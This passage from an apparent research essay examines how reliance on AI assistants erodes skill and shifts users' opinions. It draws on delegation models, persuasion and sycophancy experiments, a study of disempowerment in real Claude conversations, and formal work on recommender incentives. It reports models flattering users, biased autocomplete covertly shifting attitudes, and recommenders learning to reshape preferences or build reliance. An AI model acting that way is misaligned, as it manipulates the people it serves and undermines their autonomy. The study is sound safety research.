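Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, work out mathematically what happens if both effects are real. They imagine a person who faces a long series of similar tasks, such as Ruth's letters. Her skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect performance. Her delegation, p, is the share of tasks she hands to the AI. The AI's own skill, θₐ, is fixed.

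Her skill changes according to this equation:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) is her gain from practice, which is larger when she does more of the tasks herself and when she has more left to learn. The term Δpθ is her loss from disuse, which is larger when she delegates more and when she has more skill to lose. The number Δ sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) at the front keeps skill between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for mathematical convenience, not because people are known to learn that way.

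Her delegation changes too:

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here (1 − θ)² measures the errors in her own work and (1 − θₐ)² measures the errors in the AI's. The bracket is positive when the AI's work is better than hers, so she delegates more, and she delegates less when it is worse. κ sets how quickly she responds.

In the paper's default case, the AI's skill is 0.5, κ is 3 and Δ is 2. Suppose first that Ruth keeps her delegation at exactly 30%, whatever happens. Her skill settles where the gain from practice equals the loss from disuse:

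θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 0.54

Her skill settles at this level from any starting point between 0 and 1. The level is well below 1, which she would approach if she delegated nothing, but it is slightly above the AI's.

Now her delegation responds to results. She starts with a skill of 0.4 and again delegates 30%. She improves at first because she still writes most of her letters herself, but she also delegates more because the AI is better than she is. The equations give a peak skill of only about 0.43, when she is delegating about 40% of the work and forgetting as fast as she learns. From then on her skill falls, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so she delegates still more. In the long run her skill approaches 0 and her delegation approaches 100%.

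If she had started by delegating 20%, her skill would eventually have passed 0.5. Her own letters would then have been better than the AI's, so she would have delegated less, practised more and ended close to perfect skill with almost no delegation. These extremes are the model's only two stable outcomes, and her starting skill and delegation determine which one she reaches. At a skill of 0.4, the boundary between them is at about 24% delegation. The boundary rises with skill, so a beginner can cross it by delegating much less than an expert would have to.

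Ruth's average error falls from 0.36 to about 0.33 as soon as she begins to delegate 30% of her tasks. But Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will, after some point, do worse than if they had never used it. If Ruth comes to rely on the AI fully, this gap never closes, because her error approaches the AI's own level of 0.25, while without the AI it would have approached 0.

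### Why a better AI makes full reliance more likely

It might seem that a better assistant would at least make the loop less dangerous. In the model it does the reverse. These outcomes come from the same equations, with κ and Δ unchanged:

| AI's skill | Person's starting skill | Starting delegation | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | Full skill |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 30% | Full reliance |
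| 0.5 | 0.7 | 20% | Full skill |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% | Full reliance |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 20% | Full reliance |

A person stops increasing her delegation only when her own work becomes better than the AI's. When the AI's skill is 0.8, she has to improve more to reach that point. She also delegates more at every step, because the gap between her work and the AI's is wider, so she gets less practice. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for any starting skill, raising the AI's skill never raises the boundary, and that the boundary falls towards zero as the AI approaches perfection. Someone who is safely skilled today could therefore end up on the wrong side of the boundary after a few AI upgrades, without having changed her habits. The better AI also produces better work, so it takes longer for her to fall behind where she would have been without it.

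Ruth's demand for the assistant rises in this model because her ability falls. Her tastes stay the same. She always wants good letters, and she delegates when the AI writes better ones than she does. In Emerson's terms she becomes more dependent, even though she values the result no more than before. This is the clearest example so far of how reliance changes choices while preferences stay the same. The AI has no goal and does not manipulate her by flattering her, holding anything back or trying to be needed. Whether a system could gain by steering people this way is a separate question.

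### What the model assumes

The outcomes are extreme partly because the model is simplified. Huang and Vishnoi assume that unused skill decays to 0, and a higher level would leave Ruth with some ability. In another version, she also learns by studying the AI's output. If she learns from it half as strongly as she forgets, her skill in the default case ends at about 0.17, but she still delegates everything. The pattern of two outcomes held in the other variations they tried, which included noisy feedback, several skills instead of one, and an AI whose output depends partly on the user's own skill.

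The assumption I find hardest to accept is that anyone who practises enough can become perfect, and so overtake any imperfect AI. If Ruth's skill could never reach the AI's, the bracket in the delegation equation would always be positive, and she would drift into full reliance if she delegated at all to begin with. The good outcome is therefore possible only for tasks at which people can still outperform the AI. For other tasks, though, losing the skill may matter less, at least while the AI is available.

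The model also leaves out most reasons for delegating. Ruth might hand over a letter because she is tired, even if she writes better than the assistant. Huang and Vishnoi note that their measure of error could include time and effort, which would make the AI more attractive and lower the boundary. If Ruth overestimates the AI, she delegates as though it were as good as she thinks, and more starting points lead to full reliance.

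She also never looks ahead. A person who foresaw losing her skills might practise on purpose, but foresight may not be enough. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Caosun and Aral (2026) in which a decision-maker who looks ahead can still rationally adopt AI in a way that leads to long-run skill loss. Caosun and Aral call this an "augmentation trap".

### Related models from economics

Aouad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, workers choose how much effort to make. Effort is a burden that skill or AI can replace, but it also builds future skill. At any given level of skill, more AI help never lowers output. But workers respond by making less effort, so over time fewer of them remain highly skilled, and average output can fall. If the AI is also unreliable and some workers are better than others at judging its output, the workforce can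 split into high-skill and low-skill groups, because those with an early advantage put in more effort and pull further ahead. This split is between people using the same AI, whereas Huang and Vishnoi's two outcomes are paths that one person might take.

The person who loses the skill may not be the one who decides how much to delegate. Singh and colleagues model a firm that chooses how far to involve its workers in tasks that the AI does better. Involving them lowers output now but keeps them able to take over when the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs this fallback less and may let its workers lose the skill. A worker who can change jobs has some protection, since a firm may have to offer her the chance to build skill to attract her, but this protection tends to favour workers who are already fairly skilled. If Ruth's trustees told her to send every letter through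 the assistant, her skill could fade even if she would have chosen to practise.

### What evidence would calibrate it

Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a guide to general patterns, and their only worked calibration uses invented data, but they explain how to estimate its parts from real people. Delegation is the share of tasks that a person hands over. Researchers have to estimate her skill from randomly chosen tasks that she does without AI, because the tasks she chooses to keep may be the easy ones. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* similarly proposes giving people regular "AI-off" tests and dividing the change in their scores by the time between tests to measure how fast their unaided ability drifts.

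Existing data rarely measure both people's AI use and their unaided ability. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning but are small, while usage records from AI products cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they can do alone. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

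The two endoscopy studies can't settle the matter either, because both are compatible with the model. It predicts that unaided skill falls while people delegate, as it seems to have done in Poland, and recovers once they stop, as it may have done in Norway. The Norwegian doctors stopped because the trial took the AI away, not because their own work had become better than the AI's. Its removal broke the loop that the model describes.

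To test the model properly, researchers would need to let people use the AI as much as they liked for months and check their unaided skill at random times. They could delay access for some participants, or require some early practice, and see whether small differences at the start grew into large ones. They could also give some people a better AI and see whether full reliance began from a lower level of use. If people who started with equal skill but relied on the AI to different degrees in the first few weeks ended up equally skilled, that would count against the model.

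## Do people who rely on an assistant accept its suggestions more readily?

Ruth's weaker writing gives the assistant more influence over her only if it changes how she responds to its suggestions. She could write worse letters and still make up her own mind about the lease. Accepting suggestions more readily could mean checking the assistant's work less, following its advice on matters where it has never helped her before, or shifting her opinions towards the ones it expresses. Researchers have studied all three, but usually by giving every participant a brief exposure to an AI. Few studies compare people who rely heavily on an assistant with otherwise similar people who don't.

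### Do reliant people check less?

Many people accept an AI's answers with little checking even before they have had time to become reliant on it. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their three experiments with 1,372 participants. People worked on puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong, and they could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Accurate answers improved people's scores, while wrong ones left them scoring lower than people who had no AI. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

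Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured compliance more directly. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's judgement, and could then change their answer. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed, so almost all the changes came from the AI's advice rather than second thoughts.

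Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If an assistant is right 98 times in 100, checking every answer wastes time. Researchers call trust well calibrated when it matches the system's actual accuracy. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites work in which people's trust responded to both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. If reliant people accept more *wrong* answers than other people do, that would therefore be a better warning sign than high acceptance overall.

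To calibrate their trust, people need to find out when the assistant was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this by giving groups of participants assistants that differed in accuracy and measuring how persuasive each one was. In the first experiment, participants received feedback after each conversation and came to rely more on the assistants with better records. The second experiment, with 144 psychology students, gave no feedback. The assistant moved people's confidence towards its position by 46, 43 and 45 percentage points in the three groups, so its record made almost no difference. People's willingness to accept its advice also didn't change as the conversations went on.

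That last result is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that people defer more just because they have used an assistant more. But it suggests that reliance may do less to raise people's acceptance of suggestions than to keep it from falling when it should. Ruth stopped checking because the answers were usually right, so she now rarely learns when one is wrong. If the assistant got worse, or gave poor advice about leases, she might still trust it as much as she did in the summer.

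The students were also harder to persuade when they started out more confident in their own answers. If Ruth loses confidence as she loses skill, she may accept the assistant's suggestions more often. If she stays confident because the finished letters still look good, as Shaw and Nave's results suggest she might, she may feel no need to check them.

### Does trust carry over to new matters?

Ruth came to trust her assistant because it wrote letters well, which is fairly weak evidence that it can advise her on whether to renew a lease. If she trusts its advice on the lease just as much, its success at one task has given it influence over another.

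There is some evidence that distrust spreads between algorithms. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier study of a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Trust may spread too, but people often react more strongly to failures than to successes, so evidence that distrust spreads doesn't establish that trust does.

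The comfort Ruth gets in the evenings could also make her more willing to follow advice, as Emerson's account of dependence would predict. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested two features that might have this effect, a warm manner and the use of personal context. Participants chose to approve or reject, talked to an AI, and then chose again. In every condition, between 38% and 44% switched from approval to rejection. Trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust measured that predicted whether people followed the AI, and the study found no evidence that warmth or personal context changed decisions by affecting trust.

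On this evidence, Ruth would follow the assistant's advice about the lease because its letters had been good, and its kindness would add little. But one warm conversation is a weak test of attachment. Kirk and colleagues, who also measured reliance, detected an effect of warmth on interest in companionship only after a month of conversations.

### Do people take on the assistant's opinions?

The strongest experiments on opinion involve writing. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant that suggested text biased for or against social media were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the assistant's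 view.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 participants. People wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an autocomplete tool offered biased suggestions. Their reported attitudes then moved towards the AI's position. A news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale.

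Most participants didn't notice the change. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the change. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had more effect than ready-made arguments people were given to read. The researchers' explanation is that people in effect write the biased view themselves, and expressing a view can change what a person believes. This can't be the full explanation if, as Particle.news reports, the change also occurred in people who did not accept the suggested text.

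An open argument seems to have much less effect. Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, assigned 266 people either to read a static statement against their view on a controversial topic or to debate the topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot set to start from the opposing position. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's stance shifted substantially towards theirs. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant made both shifts larger.

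These results may be compatible, because a person in a debate knows that the other side wants to change her mind and has reason to prepare counterarguments, while a person who accepts help with a paragraph is thinking about the paragraph. Ruth uses her assistant mostly for help with writing, so the writing experiments are closer to her situation. But the participants in those experiments had no history of relying on the assistant. The experiments therefore show that an assistant can shift opinions without reliance, but not whether reliance makes the shift larger.

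An opinion taken from an assistant can also keep affecting a person's choices after she stops consulting the assistant. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how this could happen. It defines belief offloading as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain, retrieve or revise a belief. The process begins with uptake, when a user encounters belief-laden content from the AI. It ends with integration, when she seems to hold the belief independently and it has become part of her wider system of beliefs. Suppose Ruth asks in spring whether the charity should accept money from a gambling company, and the assistant advises against it. In autumn she argues against a similar donation and thinks of the argument as her own. A measure of compliance would count this as a decision she made for herself.

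The definition doesn't establish how often this happens, but an experiment on a simpler kind of judgement suggests that it can. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify images in an invented medical diagnosis task with the help of a fictitious AI that made noticeable, systematic errors. After working with its recommendations, people made the same kind of error without them. Classifying images is, however, very different from deciding what a charity should stand for.

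### Flattery and the wish to return

Reliance might also grow because an assistant agrees with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the humans did. In disputes from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

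The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Two used imagined disputes. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own, over eight turns, with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who had talked to the endorsing AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In messages that participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, half of those who had received an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received a disapproving one.

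Across the imagined and live disputes, people rated the competence and integrity of the AI that endorsed them between 6% and 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. This is a plausible first step towards greater reliance. But the experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap could reflect dislike of an AI that told people they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions to return, not actual visits.

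They also didn't test whether people who trusted the flattering AI would later accept advice they didn't want to hear. The AI had moved people towards a conclusion that already suited them. Ruth might return to an assistant because it agrees with her in a dispute with a trustee, then reject its advice the first time it agrees with the trustee.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it, although an AI had written all of them. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it changed their judgements just as much. This suggests that advice can influence people just as much even when they trust it less. Asking people how much they trust an assistant is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they do with its advice.

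### Dependence in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for these patterns in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Another AI model graded the conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, which the researchers call "disempowerment potential". About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

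Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the severe cases, users asked for the exact wording of one romantic message after another over 50 to 100 exchanges, and accepted the text with little or no change.

The study also graded four "amplifying factors": treating the assistant as an authority, attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Disempowerment potential was generally more common when each factor was more severe, and the pattern was especially clear for dependence and vulnerability. This is the most direct evidence that reliance and influence occur together in real use.

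But part of the association comes from how the two scales are defined. In the grading scheme, signs of moderate dependence include bringing many problems to the assistant, and regularly asking it what to do counts as moderate potential for distorted action. A conversation in which a user asks for one decision after another could therefore score highly on both scales, whether or not she follows the answers.

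Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the influence had taken effect, such as a user regretting a message the AI had drafted or acting on a false belief it had confirmed. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, these signs were more common when any of the four factors was more severe, and the link was strongest for attachment and for treating the assistant as an authority. These figures depend less on overlapping definitions, but a user who treats the assistant as a confidant is probably more likely to tell it how things turned out, so the grader would find more signs. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they probably missed many cases, and they could not follow users as their reliance grew.

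Users' ratings depended on whether they recognised the harm. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with signs that a user had adopted a false belief received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users had acted against their values, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings could therefore discourage influence that people notice and come to regret, but they offer little protection against influence that goes unnoticed.

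Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, the kind of model that supplies the reward in training, would give disempowering replies higher scores. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers with the highest scores did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The scores therefore neither reflected users' apparent liking for such conversations nor counteracted it.

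### Why heavy users would accept more anyway

Even a perfect measure of reliance and acceptance in everyday use could mislead, because people who are inclined to trust an assistant may both use it more and accept more of what it suggests. Suppose half of all users are trusting and half are wary. Trusting users accept 60% of suggestions and wary ones accept 30%, however much they use the assistant. Suppose also that 80% of trusting users become heavy users, compared with 20% of wary ones. Average acceptance is then:

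heavy users: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

light users: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

Heavy users accept the assistant's suggestions at a rate 18 percentage points higher, although reliance has changed nobody's behaviour. If Ruth were a trusting person, she would probably have followed the advice about the lease in January too.

Researchers could try to correct for this by asking people how trusting they are, but general trust may not be the right trait to measure. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites studies in which people who generally trusted automation began relying on it earlier. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites others in which general trust did not predict reliance on AI advice. Trust may depend more on the particular system and on how its last few answers turned out.

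Other causes could produce the same correlation. Someone going through a separation may rely on the assistant and also be easier to persuade because she is exhausted. Accepting suggestions may also lead to reliance, since a person who benefits from following good advice has a reason to come back.

The same difficulty affects evidence that people grow more sceptical with experience. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and could change it after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the AI wrongly disagreed with them, people who had used AI before switched to its answer 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people who hadn't. When the AI was right, the figures were 47.1% and 51.0%. So experienced users were warier in general, and only somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. Experience may have made them warier, but they had chosen to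 use AI before the study and may have differed from the others from the start. In *Personalized to Persuade*, by contrast, people who knew more about AI were more likely to follow it.

### A trial that would separate reliance from trust

A better test would make a randomly chosen group more reliant on an assistant than another group, then measure whether they accept its suggestions on an unrelated matter more often. No published trial appears to have done this, though one may exist. The experiments with feedback varied how accurate an assistant had been, and Kirk and colleagues varied how warm it was. Accuracy or warmth could change how people respond to advice without making them more reliant.

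Such a trial might recruit a few thousand office workers who had never used a particular assistant. For three months, one group would have it write their letters and plan their weeks. A second group would use it just as often, but it would coach them to do the same work themselves. A third group would get access later. The researchers would need to keep the assistant equally accurate for the first two groups and tell both equally often whether it had been right. Otherwise, the two groups might differ not only in how much they relied on the assistant but also in what they had learned about its accuracy.

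At the end, all participants would make a choice in an area where the assistant had never helped them, such as picking a pension plan for an imaginary colleague. They would first choose on their own, then see a suggestion to switch. The researchers would randomize whether the suggestion was good or bad, and whether it came from the familiar assistant or one the participants had never used. They would record who switched and who opened the documents needed to check the suggestion. A month later, they could use a seemingly unrelated survey to ask about opinions the assistant had expressed in passing.

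If reliance itself makes people more compliant, the first group should accept more bad suggestions than the second. If this happened only with the familiar assistant, the influence would be specific to that product. If it happened with an unfamiliar one too, the habit of deferring would have spread to AI in general. Similar results in the first two groups would suggest that reliance has little effect beyond what people learn from experience.

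The trial would have to be large. If 40% of the second group switched and reliance raised this to 45%, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from one choice per person. Recording several choices from each person would reduce that number. A small effect could still matter if an assistant makes suggestions to the same person every day.

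## Why do models of preference change treat reliance as neutral?

If reliance makes Ruth readier to adopt the assistant's suggestions, a developer who wants to leave her preferences alone also has to monitor her reliance. The main formal models of preference change, which were designed to protect people's tastes, don't account for this. They either omit reliance or treat it as something a system may freely influence, though the mathematics requires neither choice. Most of these models describe recommender systems, which pick articles, videos or products to show people, so their closest equivalent to reliance is a user's habit of coming back.

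### Models in which only tastes move

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) describes two ways of modelling how recommendations change people. Some researchers borrow equations from psychology or from the study of how opinions spread. Others learn the pattern of change from records of what users saw and chose. Both approaches usually model changes in opinions or tastes. For example, one of the models reviewed represents each user's position on a topic as a number between −1 and 1.

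Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used data to learn how users' preferences change. At each step, the recommender shows a user several items, the user picks one, and the user's preferences may change. A neural network learns from past recommendations and choices to predict the user's next preferences. A developer can then simulate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone uses it.

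The developer also needs to know which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues define two baselines that they regard as fairly safe and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a bad change. One baseline is the user's starting preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which stands in for having no recommender. During training, the recommender earns reward for showing items that people would value under their current preferences and under both baselines. This in effect penalizes it for moving people away from the baselines.

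They tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable in some regions of "preference space" than in others, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. These are the scores for recommenders that the researchers trained for long-run engagement, with full knowledge of how the simulated users behaved:

| Preferences used to judge the items | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
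|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender gave people what they had come to want, but would earlier have found worthless. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and sharply raised the other two scores.

This set-up does not model reliance separately. Every simulated user looks at a selection at every step, so nobody can start using the recommender more or stop using it. The random recommender also gets as much use as the one under test, so if heavy use by itself changed people's tastes, the change would largely cancel out when the two are compared. Comparing users' later preferences with their starting ones could still reveal it.

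Carroll and colleagues allow for a wider internal state, which includes whatever else affects a user's later behaviour, but their method doesn't model it explicitly. In the simulation, this state includes the user's expectations about future recommendations, and users drift towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy. That resembles what Emerson called cost reduction, in which a dependent person's values shift to make the dependence easier to bear. But no variable measures how much of a person's life depends on the system.

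The method infers preferences from choices, so it could also misclassify reliance as taste. If a user picked the first suggestion out of habit, the network might count that as evidence that she liked it. The penalty could then make the recommender less likely to build the habit, though only by accident.

### A framework that leaves the choice open

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general framework. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which, at each step, an agent takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the agent receives a reward. Normally the function that calculates the reward is fixed. In the paper's version, that function represents what a person wants, and it can change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

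Their model separates an external state, *s*, from the person's cognitive state, *θ*. The cognitive state includes anything in the person that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. They define a system as influencing her if *θ* is likely to develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

Reliance could go in either part of the model. The colleague who no longer reads Ruth's drafts belongs in the external state. Ruth's trust in the assistant probably belongs in the cognitive state, because it affects how she judges an answer. Her writing skill is harder to place because, although it is internal to her, it counts as part of *θ* only if losing it changes how she evaluates things, for example by making a mediocre draft look good.

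This placement determines what counts as influence. If a modeller puts all of Ruth's reliance in *s*, an assistant could make her completely dependent without influencing her in the paper's sense. If the modeller puts it in *θ*, even trust that the assistant has earned through good advice counts as influence. One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare permits only policies that leave *θ* on its natural course. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing. Putting reliance in *θ* could therefore make a cautious system useless.

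In one of the paper's examples, the cognitive state includes trust. A recommender shows clickbait, which earns high engagement at first but leaves the user disillusioned with its recommendations. So the framework can represent reliance if the modeller includes it. Carroll and colleagues discuss whether a passing appetite or a changed belief should count as a change in what a person wants, and they leave the decision to whoever applies the framework.

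### Delicate state and path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues have the designer make that decision explicitly, by choosing which parts of the world to protect as delicate state. The rest is robust state, which the system is free to use. A part is delicate if it is both "subtle" and "manipulable". It is subtle if the designer can't easily specify a reward for it. A person's political beliefs are an example, because there may be no acceptable way to rank them. A part is manipulable if a system with an incentive to influence it could easily do harm.

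Their method removes the system's control incentive over the delicate state. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains control incentives with the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online would affect attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because they can't change who falls ill.

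To find possible control incentives, a designer draws an arrow from each cause to its effect and looks for a route of this form:

decision → variable → reward

If no such route passes through a variable, the system can have no control incentive over it. If there is one, an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the details. In a recommender that earns reward from clicks, two such routes might be:

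recommendation → preferences → clicks

recommendation → loyalty → clicks

A path-specific objective counts the reward that travels along some routes and leaves out the rest. For each action, Farquhar and colleagues calculate the following score:

path-specific score = expected reward if the system takes the action while the delicate state follows its baseline course

The designer can set the baseline by simulating what would have happened under a trustworthy default policy, by using a rule for how the delicate state tends to change, or by freezing that state at its current value. The system's action can't alter the baseline in any of these cases, so the system can't raise its score by changing the delicate state.

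Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1, and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and calculates the reward as if the person stays on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to the change but has no incentive to cause it.

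Such an agent isn't trying to keep the delicate state constant either. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. The penalty in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues is closer to an incentive to preserve preferences.

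### The loyalty experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. The simulation contains ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each type of reader has a level of interest in each topic and a level of loyalty to the service. After the recommender puts an article at the top of a reader's page, two things change in the original version:

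new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the article's topic

new interest in the topic = old interest + 0.003

The simulation then rescales the reader type's interests so that they don't grow without limit. Loyalty determines how likely each type of reader is to visit next. A type whose loyalty is 1 point higher than another's visits about 2.7 times as often.

The second equation doesn't contain loyalty, so an article raises a loyal reader's interest by the same 0.003 as anyone else's. Loyalty can affect interests only indirectly, because loyal readers visit more often and so see more articles. The simulation therefore can't show what would happen if each suggestion had a greater effect on people who relied on the service more.

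Krueger and colleagues studied when a recommender would learn to change its readers instead of predicting them better. They trained each recommender only to predict the next click, but they also used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. A recommender whose readers have become easier to predict is then more likely to be kept and copied, even though it has never learned to plan ahead. With this selection, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

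The same effect appeared in a simpler test, in which a learner plays a game against its own past choices. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A learner with a discount factor of 0, which gives no weight to later reward, should never cooperate. Without selection, learners almost never did, but in large populations with selection they often cooperated. So a developer can't assume that a system has no long-term incentives just because each of its updates is based only on immediate reward.

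Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had made itself. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. Farquhar and colleagues found that moving the learners slowed the change in users' interests at first but eventually led to more change, because it made the recommender more accurate.

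In their experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust. They assumed it was wrong to try to influence preferences but "fine to build loyalty by giving a good service". To select the best recommenders, they scored each one as though readers' interests had followed the baseline. They tried all three kinds of baseline, with random recommendations as the default policy.

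Over 100 runs, readers' interests drifted more slowly under each baseline than under ordinary selection. Accuracy and the rate at which loyalty changed stayed about the same, as the researchers intended. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were completely random. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so an accurate recommender that keeps showing them their favourite topics will strengthen those interests even if it has no incentive to do so.

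Classing loyalty as robust left in place a recommender's incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict, which can improve its accuracy. The number of visits at each step is fixed, so when one type of reader visits more, the others visit less. Krueger and colleagues had treated this change in the mix of readers as a problem in its own right because of that incentive.

### What the method guarantees about reliance

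The same distinction applies to an assistant like Ruth's. Suppose the assistant earns a reward for each conversation, based on how much Ruth wants that conversation. The designer has classified her preferences as delicate and her reliance as robust. The assistant can simply help her, help in a way that changes only her preferences, or help in a way that builds reliance. The added reliance brings her back more often and also changes her preferences.

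| Way of helping | Conversations | Reward for each at her new tastes | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain help | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Changes her tastes only | 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Builds reliance, which changes her tastes | 12 | 1.5 | 18 | 12 |

Under the path-specific score, every conversation is worth 1.0, the baseline amount, so the assistant gains nothing by changing Ruth's tastes directly. It still gains 2 points by building reliance, which leads to two extra conversations, so it will choose that over plain help. Ruth's tastes will then change as much as they would have under the ordinary objective.

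The guarantee holds in this example. When the method calculates the score, it removes the direct arrow from the assistant's actions to Ruth's preferences and the arrow from her reliance to her preferences, so the assistant has no incentive to change what she wants. But her reliance still affects her preferences in the real world, and the assistant still has an incentive to build reliance. The resulting change in her preferences is a side effect that the score neither rewards nor penalises.

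Whether this counts as a failure depends on how one defines an incentive to influence people. In Farquhar and colleagues' sense, the assistant has no control incentive over Ruth's preferences. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition in the 2024 paper, where an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's cognitive state develops. By that definition, the path-specific objective in the example creates an incentive for influence, because the best available policy changes Ruth's tastes.

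Carroll and colleagues also show that judging a system by a person's original preferences may not protect those preferences. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into a life that changes his mind about it. Similarly, Ruth might have been delighted in January with an assistant that wrote all her letters, but by serving that wish, the assistant could still cause her to stop caring about how to write one.

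Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive isn't enough to make the method safe. The delicate state must also be "stable", meaning that actions not chosen to influence it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions.

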